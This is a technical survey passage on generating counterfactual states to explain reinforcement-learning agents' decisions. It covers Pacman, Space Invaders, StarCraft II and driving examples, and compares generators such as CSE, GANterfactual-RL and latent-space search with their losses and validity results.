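The past-directed question suits someone investigating a mistake. Gajcin calls its answers backward counterfactuals. The user has to say how far back the search may go, perhaps a few steps for a car crash and months or years for a medical treatment. The user should also say whether the alternative may include different chance events as well as different actions. Gajcin and colleagues point out that a farming agent can add fertiliser but cannot make it rain. They allow both kinds of change, since a different amount of rain can show how the weather affects the outcome.

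Forward counterfactuals answer questions about the future. Psychologists call them prefactuals and have found that they engage different mental processes from statements about the past. "Had your income been higher" and "if your income rises" describe the same altered input to a classifier, but for an agent, statements about the past and the future can require different states. In chess, for example, a pawn that has left e2 can be placed back there only in a counterfactual about the past, because pawns can't move backward.

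Most people who test finished agents ask what the agent responds to. Saulières describes an interface that Druce and colleagues built to help answer this question. It makes predefined changes to the picture, such as moving the player, and shows several altered versions of the same state with the action the agent would take in each. The altered versions don't have to be reachable from the original state.

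Gajcin and Dusparic's complaint about the chess position therefore applies to the future-directed question. Gajcin's thesis distinguishes explaining an agent from advising on a correction, because a correction uses actions the agent would not have chosen. It still requires reachability for explanations, because unconnected states may never occur. Checking states against the rules handles that problem more directly, without discarding real positions from other games.

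### When a tester wants impossible states

A developer looking for faults may object to all these constraints, because accidental correlations and vulnerabilities to attack may show up only on unusual inputs. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to Atari frames to indicate an expert's most likely move. The agent trained on these frames played well, but saliency maps showed that it based its decisions on the hint pixels.

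A plausibility constraint could have hidden this fault. The hint matches the rest of the scene in the recorded frames, so a search that favours similarity to those frames will tend to change the hint and the enemies together. A viewer may then conclude that the agent was responding to the enemies. Changing only the hint would reveal the fault, even though no recorded frame looks like that. A minimum patch size would also reject that edit if the hint is small.

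*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues more generally for going beyond the original environment. It distinguishes states that the agent visits, states that other agents could visit and states that occur only if someone modifies the environment. States taken from other agents often differ in several ways at once, so the tester cannot tell which difference caused a failure. A simulator with adjustable settings lets the tester change one thing at a time and find out where the agent fails.

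The constraint on changes should depend on the question being asked. Gajcin also expects different uses to need different measures. A sea with two submarines tells people little about how the agent plays the game. To find out what could break the agent, they need inputs that may arise after deployment, through a faulty sensor, an attacker or a change in the environment. The hint matters for this second purpose because it will be missing in real use, even though every training frame contained it.

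This reply works less well for faults that nobody suspects, because the tester can't know in advance which constraint to relax. Sensible-looking explanations from a constrained search alone are no evidence that the policy is robust, so a cautious tester would run two searches. The first keeps the constraints and produces the explanations. The second drops the likeness and reachability constraints and produces a separate list of weaknesses, each with a note on how the input could arise. The tester should also record how many valid candidates each constraint rejected and look at a sample of them.

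### The agent's own play as a measure of what is possible

When no training set exists, a substitute can be built by letting the agent play and storing the states it visits. Gajcin and Dusparic call this the most straightforward option and accept it for counterfactuals that change only state features. Under this approach, a state counts as realistic if the agent is likely to reach it by following its own policy.

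A test that accepts only frames similar to those from the agent's own play makes the agent's habits the standard for judging it. For example, a Pacman agent that always keeps its distance from ghosts produces no frames with a ghost next to it. The test would reject such frames as unrealistic, although the game allows them and a tester would want to know what the agent does there. A skilled agent leaves more of these gaps than a clumsy one because it avoids more situations.

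The agent is also likely to behave unexpectedly in the missing states. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses an example with background colours to explain why. A policy that learns from only a few states can come to rely on a correlation that happens to hold in them, and it is then likely to fail in other states it could reach in the same environment. If the recordings contain the same correlation, a search that stays close to them will not separate the correlated features.

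Recordings from random play, earlier versions of the agent and people fill some of the gaps. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such alternatives may differ less from the agent's behaviour than one expects, and that the difference can be hard to measure. A user can at least check how strict the likeness test is by setting its threshold to accept 99% of the agent's own states that were not used to build the test, then applying it to states from other players. If it rejects 40% of those, it is ruling out many states that occur in the game. It is then safer to use likeness only to rank the candidates and to use the rules to reject them.

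### A specification for one explanation

A user can make most of these choices before looking at any method. The specification below is an example for the Pacman scene, in which the agent did not go right towards the pill. Its numbers are starting points that the user should adjust after a trial with a few viewers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What does the agent respond to in this scene? |
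| Counterfactual action | Right |
| Allowed changes | Positions of the ghosts, consistent across all four frames |
| Fixed features | Walls, pills and Pacman's position |
| Rules | One Pacman, the usual number of ghosts, nothing inside a wall |
| Perceptibility | At least nine of ten viewers can point to the change |
| Likeness to recorded states | Use for ranking only; include play by people and other agents |
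| Reachability, recency and certainty | Not required |
| Validity | The agent goes right when it receives the altered frames, prepared as in normal play |
| Record to keep | Number of valid candidates that each test rejected, with examples |

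## Training a generator to draw alternative states

The Pacman specification lists which objects may move and which rules every frame must obey. A trained generator takes no such list as input. It learns from recordings what the game's frames look like and which features tend to go with each action, then draws a complete altered frame. Whether people can see the change and whether the game allows it depends on what the generator's training happened to reward.

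In 2021, Olson and colleagues published the first such system for agents that play from images. Huber and colleagues call it CSE (Counterfactual State Explanations). Their own simpler design, GANterfactual-RL, followed in 2023 and beat CSE on every measure they computed. Image generation has since shifted to other techniques, but GANterfactual-RL is still in use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* includes it in a software library and adds a version for states that are not images.

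### Separating the scene from the action

CSE needs access to the inside of the agent's network, which it treats as two parts. The first part, A, turns the input frames into a short list of numbers, z = A(s). The second part turns z into a probability for each action, π(z). The list has 32 numbers for Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders agents and 256 for the Pacman agents that Huber and colleagues tested later. States and action probabilities recorded while the trained agent plays the game are used to train several other networks.

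An encoder, E, compresses the state into a code, E(s). The generator, G, receives this code and the agent's action probabilities and has to redraw the state. Both networks learn by reducing the squared error between the drawing and the original:

$$L_{AE} = \mathbb{E}_s\,\lVert G(E(s), \pi(z)) - s \rVert_2^2$$

The plan is to keep the code E(s) after training and give G different probabilities, so that it draws a frame that matches them. But the loss alone does not force G to use the probabilities. If E(s) already records where every ghost is, G can redraw the frame from the code alone, and changing the probabilities will not change the picture.

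Olson and colleagues therefore train the encoder to discard information about the action. A discriminator, D, tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from the code:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_s\,\lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(z) \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder is rewarded for making D as uncertain as possible. Entropy, H, measures that uncertainty. With five actions, it is highest when D gives each of them 20%. The encoder's full loss is then

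$$L_E = L_{AE} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\,H\bigl(D(E(s))\bigr)$$

If the code no longer reveals the action, G has to get that information from π(z), so changing the probabilities should change the picture. The code still has to describe the walls, the pills and everything else unrelated to the choice. Without the code, G would have to draw a whole maze from five probabilities and could at best produce a blurred average of many frames.

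The weight λ has to balance these demands. Some features, above all the position of the player's figure, both predict the action and are essential to the scene. If λ is too high, the encoder discards that position and G can't reliably reproduce it. This may explain a picture from the game Ms Pacman that Saulières reproduces. The agent moves right in the query state, and Ms Pacman is missing from CSE's counterfactual state for "move left". She is partly visible in GANterfactual-RL's picture in the same comparison.

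### Choosing the probabilities

The user asks for one action, but G needs a probability for every action. Olson and colleagues reject the obvious choice, 100% for the counterfactual action and 0% for the others, because a real agent hardly ever produces such an output. G has not learned to draw a state that matches it, so the picture is unrealistic.

They look instead for an internal state z of the agent that is close to the actual one but makes the counterfactual action the most probable. A free search over z would meet the same problem as a free search over pixels, since most combinations of 32 or 256 numbers never occur inside the agent. So they first train a Wasserstein autoencoder on the recorded values of z. One network, E_w, compresses z into a code, and another, R_w, restores it. The loss is

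$$L_{WAE} = \mathbb{E}_z\,\lVert R_w(E_w(z)) - z \rVert_2^2 + \beta\,M$$

M measures how far the overall distribution of codes departs from a simple distribution chosen in advance. Including this term spreads the codes fairly evenly through their space, so a short step from a recorded code should lead to another realistic one. Otherwise, the codes could form separate clusters, and a search moving from one cluster towards another would pass through codes that don't represent realistic states.

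The search then looks for the nearest code whose restored z makes the agent prefer the counterfactual action a′:

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w}\,\lVert z_w - E_w(z)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \arg\max_a\,\pi(R_w(z_w))_a = a'$$

Gradient descent cannot handle a yes-or-no condition directly, so the method replaces it with a penalty that shrinks as the probability of a′ rises. The final picture is s′ = G(E(s), π(R_w(z_w\*))).

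This design has two weaknesses. First, the search may have changed z in a way that corresponds to one particular ghost, but G receives only the resulting probabilities, say 45% for right and 40% for left, and must generate a scene to match. Second, the nearest suitable code tends to lie where the counterfactual action is only slightly more probable than the original one, so a small inaccuracy in the drawing is enough to make the agent return to its original action. Training never runs the agent on the finished picture to correct this.

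### Keeping bullets in the picture

Squared error also gives large surfaces more weight than small objects. Suppose a grey frame has 6,400 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and G leaves out a bullet that covers four of them, causing an error of 0.5 in each. The missing bullet adds 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the loss. If the other 6,396 pixels are each wrong by 0.02, which nobody would notice, they add about 2.6. Training will therefore do more to correct the background than to restore the bullet.

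A missing bullet would spoil the explanation, because a viewer would assume that the bullet mattered to the agent. Olson and colleagues clip the loss to protect small objects. In the usual form of clipping, a pixel's error ℓ counts as max(ℓ, c), where c is a small constant. With c = 0.001, every background pixel in the example has the same fixed loss, so the networks can reduce the total only by improving the bullet. Slight errors can remain all over the background, and although they are invisible, they lower sparsity.

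### Translating between groups of states

GANterfactual-RL drops the search and most of these networks. Huber and colleagues sort recorded states into groups by the action the agent chose in them:

$$A_i = \{\, s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

To explain why Pacman went left, the generator translates a frame from the "left" group into the "right" group. Translating images between groups was already an established task. A familiar example is turning horses into zebras while leaving the meadow unchanged. The team uses StarGAN, which Choi and colleagues developed mainly for photographs of faces and which handles many groups with a single generator. They keep most of its original settings, but they don't mirror images during training because a mirrored Atari frame, unlike a mirrored face, may be impossible in the game or belong to a different action.

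The generator receives a frame and a target action. The discriminator has two outputs, a realism score D_src and a guess D_cls at the action the agent would choose. Three losses train the two networks against each other. The adversarial loss concerns realism:

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_s[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\bigl[(\lVert\nabla_{\hat{s}} D_{src}(\hat{s})\rVert_2 - 1)^2\bigr]$$

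The discriminator learns to raise this value by scoring real frames high and generated frames low. The generator learns to lower it by drawing frames that score high. The last term keeps the score from changing too steeply or too gently between real and generated frames. Without it, the discriminator could widen the gap by scaling up all its scores.

The classification loss concerns the action. On recorded frames, the discriminator learns to guess what the agent did. On generated frames, the generator learns to make that guess equal the target:

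$$L_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\bigl[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\bigr]$$

If D_cls gives the target action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

The reconstruction loss is there to keep the rest of the scene as it was. The generator translates the frame to the target action and back to the original one, and the result should match the frame it started with:

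$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1$$

Huber and colleagues give this loss a weight of 10 and the classification loss a weight of 1. They train for 200,000 steps with 16 images per step, and update the discriminator five times for each generator update.

Training doesn't use the agent once the recordings have been made, so the method works with any agent, and the team applied it to three different learning algorithms. But the generator is trained only to get the intended response from D_cls, which imitates the agent. If D_cls imitates it incorrectly, the agent itself may not respond to the generated picture as intended.

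Another weakness of the reconstruction loss is that it never compares the query state with the counterfactual state. When the first translation removes a ghost, the second must put it back in exactly the same place, which is possible only if the intermediate picture still shows where the ghost was. The loss therefore encourages the generator to leave a faint trace of the ghost, or to alter it without removing it completely. This may contribute to the visual flaws that some participants complained about in Huber and colleagues' user study.

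### Cleaning the recordings

The networks learn about the agent only from the recordings, so the composition of the recordings matters a great deal. Huber and colleagues identify three problems with the stream of frames that CSE uses. First, consecutive frames are nearly the same. Second, a trained agent repeats a few good routes, so identical states recur across games. Third, some actions are much rarer than others, so their groups contain few examples.

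As a remedy, the team first has the agent take a random action 20% of the time during play, so that it reaches more varied states. They leave out the states in which it acted randomly, because a random action doesn't show what the agent would have chosen. They then delete duplicates and discard frames for the more common actions until all actions are equally common.

To measure the effect of these steps, they trained a second generator for one Pacman agent without them and tested both generators on the same clean data. Validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and sparsity from 0.73 to 0.50. This is one comparison on one agent, and it removed all the steps at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped most.

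Cleaning can also remove most of the data. The team recorded 400,000 states per agent. After cleaning, more than 230,000 remained for two of the Pacman agents, but only 40,580 remained for a third, which earned its reward by staying alive. That agent also had the lowest validity and sparsity. A shortage of varied examples may be the reason, although this agent also used a different learning algorithm from the other two.

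### How often the pictures work

Huber and colleagues compared the two methods on three Pacman agents and on the two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained. The Pacman agents learned from different rewards. The blue-ghost agent learned from the game's normal score, which gives the most points for eating ghosts that have turned blue. The power-pill agent earned rewards only for power pills, and the fear-ghost agent earned them for each step it survived. One of the Space Invaders agents is flawed because it cannot see the laser cannon.

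| Agent | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Validity: CSE | Sparsity: GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity: CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, blue-ghost | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pacman, power-pill | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pacman, fear-ghost | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

GANterfactual-RL achieves a validity of 0.46 to 0.70, compared with 0.17 to 0.28 for CSE. It is also faster, taking about a hundredth of a second for one pass through the generator, while CSE's gradient descent took between 0.02 and 6 seconds on average, depending on the agent. To stay close to the earlier work, the team did not remove duplicates or balance the actions for Space Invaders. Validity was still highest for that game, so the game and the agent evidently matter at least as much as these cleaning steps.

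Huber and colleagues point out that the agents have five or six actions to choose from, so a score of 0.5 is above chance. By the same reasoning, CSE's results look very weak. A generator that always returned the query state unchanged would make the agent repeat its original action. If a test requests all actions equally often, including the original one, this generator would score 0.20 in Pacman, which has five actions, and 0.17 in Space Invaders, which has six. CSE does clearly better than that on only one of the five agents. If the test never requests the original action, the generator would score 0, and CSE's figures would show at least some effect.

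Huber and colleagues give two reasons for CSE's low scores. First, its losses use the action only when shaping the codes, so nothing ensures that the agent would choose that action when shown the final image. Second, the system focuses on codes that carry no information about the action. They think this second property is why CSE could still help people recognise the flawed agent. In the example pictures, neither method moved the cannon for that agent, but both sometimes changed it for the normal one.

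A picture can therefore be informative about an agent even if the agent doesn't choose the requested action in it. But both generators learn which features accompany an action in the recordings, and these features may not cause it. Pacman usually faces right in frames where the agent goes right, because it was already moving that way. A generator may therefore turn Pacman around as part of the translation, and a viewer may mistake that direction for the reason behind the decision. Checking that the agent chooses the requested action in the finished frame doesn't show whether the direction influenced it, because other changes in the frame may have caused the switch.

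The generator's validity is 0.46, so more than half of its pictures fail. A tester can run the agent on each picture and discard the failures, which takes little time at this speed. The remaining pictures come from situations where the generator works well, which may not be typical of the agent's play, so it helps to record which query states produced no valid picture.

### What the discriminator can judge

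The adversarial loss makes snow and other obvious defects rare. If generated frames often have a flaw that real frames lack, the discriminator can use it to tell them apart, and avoiding the flaw lowers the generator's loss. But the loss is averaged over many frames, so if one generated frame in a thousand contains two Pacmans, correcting that error hardly changes the loss. The discriminator also has no list of rules. It would have to learn from examples alone that there is always exactly one Pacman, and training would teach it this only if the generator broke the rule often enough.

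CSE lacks even this check, because its discriminator is trained to predict actions from codes. Its images look realistic only to the extent that G has learned to reconstruct real frames. CSE produced the Seaquest scene with two submarines, which a StarGAN-style discriminator would have made less likely but not ruled out.

The adversarial loss does not account for reachability, because D_src scores a single frame without comparing it to the query state. Suppose Pacman has eaten all the pills on the left side of the maze and the generator puts a few of them back. The frame looks like an early moment of the game and should score high for realism, although nothing Pacman does on this level can restore the pills. The reconstruction loss discourages such changes, but it doesn't distinguish between changes that are possible through play and those that aren't.

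The discriminator's real examples are all recordings of this agent. Like any likeness test based on the agent's own play, the discriminator may therefore classify rare situations as fake, even with the random actions. The generator will then learn not to draw them.

### One frame copied four times

Huber and colleagues' generator draws only the latest of the four frames the agent receives, because that frame generally influences the decision most. Their validity figures therefore come from scenes without motion.

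The missing motion also affects training. Two moments can have the same latest frame even though a ghost is approaching Pacman in one and retreating in the other. The agent flees in the first and carries on in the second, but D_cls receives identical pictures with different labels. If the agent flees in 70% of such cases, D_cls can do no better than predict fleeing with probability 0.7. No generator trained on single frames can show that the ghost's direction was the reason the agent fled.

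The validity test freezes the scene in addition to applying the generator's edit, and freezing alone may change the agent's action. Suppose a tester copies 100 unedited frames four times each, and the agent changes its action in 20 cases. In 5 of these, it switches to the counterfactual action. The usual test would count those 5 as successes even though the generator had changed nothing. The test can also miss an edit that would have worked in a moving scene, because the agent reacts differently to a still one.

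A simple control is to run the unedited frames first, then compute validity only over the 80 states in which the agent keeps its original action when the scene is frozen. This removes the false successes but leaves out states where motion matters most. Generating all four frames avoids the problem, but Samadi and colleagues note that it makes the generator much more complex.

### Running a world model backwards

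Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Such an agent can practise on predicted states instead of always acting in the real environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of agent to produce alternative states without a separate image translator.

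The team starts with DreamerV3, a widely used agent with a world model. The user names the action the agent should have taken, a◇. The ordinary, forward model predicts the state that this action would have led to, s◇ₜ₊₁. This shows the consequences of the action but doesn't explain why the agent preferred another one. The team therefore trains a second, reverse model on the same recordings in reverse order. It receives a later state and the action that led to it, and predicts the previous state. The team gives this model s◇ₜ₊₁ and a◇, and shows the user the resulting picture as the situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted.

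It is not obvious why an earlier state from which a◇ leads to the right place should also be one in which the agent would choose a◇. The link comes from the recordings. By Bayes' rule, an ideal reverse model learns

$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)\;\mu(a_t \mid s_t)\;\rho(s_t)$$

Here ρ is how often the state occurs in the recordings and μ is how often the agent chose the action there. A state in which the agent never took a◇ has μ = 0, and the reverse model should not produce it. But the recordings cover all of training, including early attempts by a much less skilled policy. The finished agent may choose differently in the same state, so a tester would still have to run that agent on the picture to check. Singh and colleagues report no validity rate. They judge the pictures by how well they help people identify the cause of an agent's failure, and people identified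 it more often with the pictures than without them.

Their test world is a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers ingredients for an invented coffee recipe. Each agent trained in one fixed layout of 15 by 15 squares, and the team deliberately made it depend on that layout. They then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed. The reverse model was trained only on the original layout, so it drew the missing object in its original place.

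This case favours the method because, with only one layout to learn, the prediction will resemble the query state except where someone has tampered with it. In an environment with varied layouts, many earlier states could lead to the same later one, and the loss has no term that favours the earlier state most like the query state. The prediction might then differ from the query state in ways unrelated to the action. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that the reverse model depends on what the agent explored, and that world models tend to lose information about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy.

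Unlike a discriminator, a reverse model learns how states follow one another, so a state it predicts should at least lead to a sensible next state. The agent may still be unable to reach that state from the query state.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced networks like StarGAN for generating images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. To make counterfactuals for an image classifier, researchers use the classifier's gradient to push the picture towards the wanted class at each step. *MaskDiME* (2026) reports that most of these methods are slow and need a lot of memory. It keeps the edits small by limiting the push to the regions that matter for the decision.

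In principle, the agent's probability for the counterfactual action could replace the classifier's output. The repeated cleaning should remove many of the faint patterns that a plain gradient search produces. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published such a generator for a reinforcement-learning agent, although Samadi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the field had hardly explored diffusion models. For an agent that reads several frames, the generator would need to produce a consistent sequence of pictures. A diffusion model, like a discriminator, also learns the game's rules only from examples.

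Recent work on agents mostly uses diffusion models for a different question, which is what would have happened after another action. *Look Back* (2026) trains a diffusion world model on the browser game Chrome Dino, in which a running dinosaur has to avoid obstacles. To find out what a jump would have changed, the method works back from the observed frame to the noise that would have produced it, then generates the frame again from the same noise with the other action. This is meant to keep chance events, such as which obstacles appear, the same. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that two predicted futures can both look plausible, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the action if hidden background factors also differ.

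Driving research uses world models in a similar way. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several models whose developers present videos of alternative manoeuvres as evidence of counterfactual reasoning. *CounterScene* (2026) comes closer to producing a counterfactual state. It changes one road user's behaviour just enough to make a safe scene dangerous, while a diffusion model simulates how the other vehicles react. But it aims for a dangerous outcome rather than the change in the agent's decision that a counterfactual state requires.

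Other driving studies alter the camera image and observe how the driving network responds. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests networks that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. It removes the object identified as important in that reasoning, runs the network again and compares the shift in the planned path with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) intervenes on a pedestrian, which should affect the plan, and on the lighting, which should not. Neither procedure searches for an image that produces a chosen action, so an edit may leave the decision unchanged. If removing an object has no effect, this suggests that the object did not matter on its own.

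These tests run the actual network on the altered image, but they have a version of the repeated-frame problem. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* removes the object but keeps the record of the car's recent motion. If the car had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the network still receives the record of that braking after the pedestrian is removed, and may keep slowing down because of it. The test would then underestimate the pedestrian's effect.

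*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) also keeps the past motion fixed, but it controls the edits more tightly than the game generators do. A detector first lists the objects in the front camera image. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then proposes at most one edit. A program checks the proposal against a closed list of permitted edits and skips the scene if nothing on the list applies. Otherwise, a diffusion editor redraws the image under instructions to change nothing else, though it can still alter other parts by mistake.

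## Correcting and restricting the edits

The last of these driving tests permits only edits from a fixed list, whereas the generators for game agents can change the whole frame. Researchers have limited the possible edits by moving the altered state closer to recorded states, by penalising changes to pixels that seem unimportant to the agent, and by editing objects and having the game render the frame.

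### Starting from a recorded state

The safest way to get a plausible counterfactual is to look up a recorded state, because that state has occurred. Among the recorded states where a chosen outcome differs, the one closest to the query state is called the nearest unlike neighbour. Olson and colleagues used such neighbours as a comparison in their study with people. However, even the nearest one may show a completely different moment of the game.

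Yeh and colleagues start from this lookup and then construct states closer to the query. They explain value, confidence and riskiness rather than the action. Value is the discounted reward the agent expects from the state. Confidence is high when the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. Riskiness is the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent assigns to the results of its actions. A user might ask what would make a street scene riskier for a self-driving car. If the answer adds jaywalkers, the agent seems to recognise the danger to them. The method also accepts categorical outcomes, so it could explain the chosen action instead of riskiness.

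To measure distance, the team compares two states feature by feature, as Dandl and colleagues do, but adds up the differences instead of averaging them.

The printed test of validity needs a correction. Let y_q be the outcome in the query state, y_c the outcome in the altered state and ε the smallest change that counts. The sign s is +1 if the outcome should rise and −1 if it should fall. The paper requires y_c − y_q ≥ sε, which works for rises. But suppose riskiness is 0.6 and should fall by at least 0.5. The printed test then accepts every value from 0.1 upwards, including an unchanged 0.6, and rejects 0.05. The condition that fits the description is

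$$s\,\bigl(y_c - y_q\bigr) \ge \varepsilon$$

which accepts only values of 0.1 or less in this example.

### Moving through the latent space

Yeh and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on the recorded states so that they can get closer to the query than any recording does. Its encoder, enc, turns a state into a code z, and its decoder, dec, turns a code back into a state. As in CSE, a penalty keeps the codes close to a simple distribution. They train the autoencoder together with predictors that estimate the outcomes from z, so the codes also have to capture what distinguishes a risky scene from a safe one.

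One method moves in a straight line from the query's code, z_q, to the code of its nearest unlike neighbour, z_NUN:

$$z(\alpha) = z_q + \alpha\,(z_{NUN} - z_q), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The method raises α from 0 and stops at the first point where the predicted outcome passes the validity test. If that happens only at α = 1, the result is the neighbour itself, and the team counts the interpolation as a failure. The paper prints the formula as α(z_NUN − z_q) + (1 − α)z_q, which doesn't give the neighbour at α = 1. For example, if the query's code were 2 and the neighbour's were 6, the formula would give 4 instead of 6. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's text treats α = 1 as the neighbour.

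The other method needs no neighbour. It repeatedly moves the code in the direction that changes the predicted outcome fastest:

$$z \leftarrow z + s\,\lambda_1 \nabla_z\, y(z)$$

Here y(z) is the predicted outcome and λ₁ sets the step size. The search stops when the outcome has changed enough or after 1,000 steps. This search resembles the basic search on pixels, but every candidate passes through the decoder, which has learned to produce units and buildings rather than specks.

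The decoder can still draw half a unit or a second copy of a unique building, since a search may reach codes unlike those of any recorded state. Yeh and colleagues therefore add a plausibility adjustment. They decode the code into a state x, encode x again and decode the result. An autoencoder tends to redraw unfamiliar input with familiar elements, so a large difference between the two drawings suggests that something in x is unusual. This difference is the anomaly score:

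$$\text{anom}(z) = d\bigl(x,\; dec(enc(x))\bigr), \qquad x = dec(z)$$

Suppose x contains two command posts and every training scene had one. The second drawing will probably lack one of them or blur it, and the score rises. The adjustment then moves the code in the direction that reduces the difference:

$$z \leftarrow z - \lambda_2 \nabla_z \bigl\lVert x - dec(enc(x)) \bigr\rVert$$

With interpolation, the team applies this adjustment once, at the end, and tries a range of step sizes to find the lowest anomaly score. With gradient steps, it applies the adjustment after every step, using a fixed λ₂.

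### How close and how odd the results are

Yeh and colleagues tested the three methods in three environments. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives only four numbers. Canniballs is a grid game in which the agent eats weaker entities and avoids stronger ones. The third is a custom battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each state consists of several map layers. The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of each agent and posed 600 queries per method and environment, 100 for each combination of outcome and direction. Lower values are better for both the difference from the query and the anomaly score.

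| Environment | Method | Difference from query | Anomaly score | Queries with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Nearest unlike neighbour | 1.28 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Cartpole | Interpolation | 0.86 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Cartpole | Gradient steps | 0.99 | 0.31 | 98% |
| Canniballs | Nearest unlike neighbour | 1,755 | 0.00 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Interpolation | 5.5 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Gradient steps | 18.9 | 12.56 | 99% |
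| StarCraft II | Nearest unlike neighbour | 1,746 | 7.52 | 100% |
| StarCraft II | Interpolation | 1,235 | 30.38 | 67% |
| StarCraft II | Gradient steps | 83 | 33.73 | 97% |

In StarCraft II, the nearest neighbour is on average about twenty times as far from the query as the state produced by gradient steps. A viewer shown the neighbour would be comparing two different battles and could hardly tell which differences mattered. Gradient steps avoid this problem and almost always find a valid result, but in all three environments the states they produce have much higher anomaly scores than recorded states. The paper describes the constructed states' scores as within the range of the neighbours' scores, which is hard to reconcile with the Canniballs results, where the constructed states score 12.56 and the neighbours 0.00.

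In Cartpole, interpolated states have a lower anomaly score than real recorded ones, even though they can't be more realistic than the recordings. The score measures how well this autoencoder reconstructs a state, and it may favour typical states over unusual ones that the agent has encountered.

The validity figures come from the outcome predictors because the method assumes that a tester may have only recordings of the agent. The team reports a mean squared error below 0.1 for these predictors on a scale from −1 to 1, so a typical error could be as large as 0.32, compared with the required change of 0.5 in confidence or riskiness. The predictors also read the code before the decoder turns it into a picture, and the picture may lose the detail that changed the prediction. A tester who can run the agent should give it the decoded state and compute the outcome again.

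### An autoencoder that marks its own work

To find out which anomaly scores correspond to visible mistakes, Yeh and colleagues decoded 4,176 StarCraft II scenes from points between pairs of real ones. They labelled a scene anomalous if, for example, it contained a partly drawn unit or a duplicate of a unique structure. They chose an anomaly-score threshold using just over half of the labels. On the rest, the threshold agreed with the labels in 95% of cases, while calling every scene plausible would have been right in 66%. They then counted the counterfactuals above the threshold, with and without the plausibility adjustment. They also repeated the experiment with an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct states, with the outcome predictors trained afterwards on its codes.

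| Training of the latent space | Method | Anomalous scenes without adjustment | Anomalous scenes with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and outcomes together | Interpolation | 20 | 4 |
| States and outcomes together | Gradient steps | 48 | 46 |
| States only | Interpolation | 150 | 69 |
| States only | Gradient steps | 107 | 107 |

If these counts refer to the valid results of 600 queries, the adjustment reduced the share of anomalous scenes from about 5% to 1% for interpolation, but left it at about 8% for gradient steps. This may be because interpolation tries many step sizes for the adjustment and keeps the best, while the gradient method takes one small corrective step after each larger step towards the outcome. Searching over step sizes at the end might also help the gradient method, though the team doesn't report trying this.

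The adjustment also lowered the share of valid interpolations from 69% to 67%. It moves the code after the code has passed the validity test, so the test has to run again.

Training on the outcomes made a larger difference. The latent space trained without them gave more anomalous scenes and fewer valid results, 44% instead of 67% for adjusted interpolation and 81% instead of 97% for gradient steps. This is possibly because the joint space has directions that change the outcome while keeping the scene realistic. Without training on outcomes, the search may have to move further into unfamiliar codes to get the same change.

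The autoencoder that adjusts the scenes also produces the anomaly score, so the score is bound to look better afterwards. The hand labels show that the score is related to visible mistakes in ordinary interpolated scenes, but not that it remains reliable once a search has minimised it. If the autoencoder redraws a duplicate building accurately, the score won't count the duplicate as a mistake, and the adjustment may leave it in. Someone could check a sample of adjusted scenes by labelling them by hand or scoring them with a separately trained autoencoder. A program could also count the unique structures in each scene, which would catch one of the labelled mistakes without a learned score.

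Yeh and colleagues did not test their methods with viewers. They observe that the methods change a perceptible number of features, but leave stronger safeguards against imperceptible changes to future work.

### Confining the change to salient pixels

A plausible scene may still differ from the original in many ways unrelated to the decision. SAFE-RL, the generator by Samadi and colleagues, uses a saliency map to limit where changes occur. The map m gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. They compute it from the agent's network with an existing method, Eigen-CAM, which requires access to the network's weights. The map depends only on the query state, so it is the same whichever counterfactual action the user requests.

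The generator receives the map, the counterfactual action, the agent's four grey input frames and a colour version of the latest one. It produces new content and a mask, then uses the new content where the mask is high and keeps the original pixels where it is low. The StarGAN generator in GANterfactual-RL has to redraw the background as well, and small errors there reduce sparsity.

A penalty discourages changes where the saliency is low:

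$$L_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\,\bigl\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \bigr\rVert_1$$

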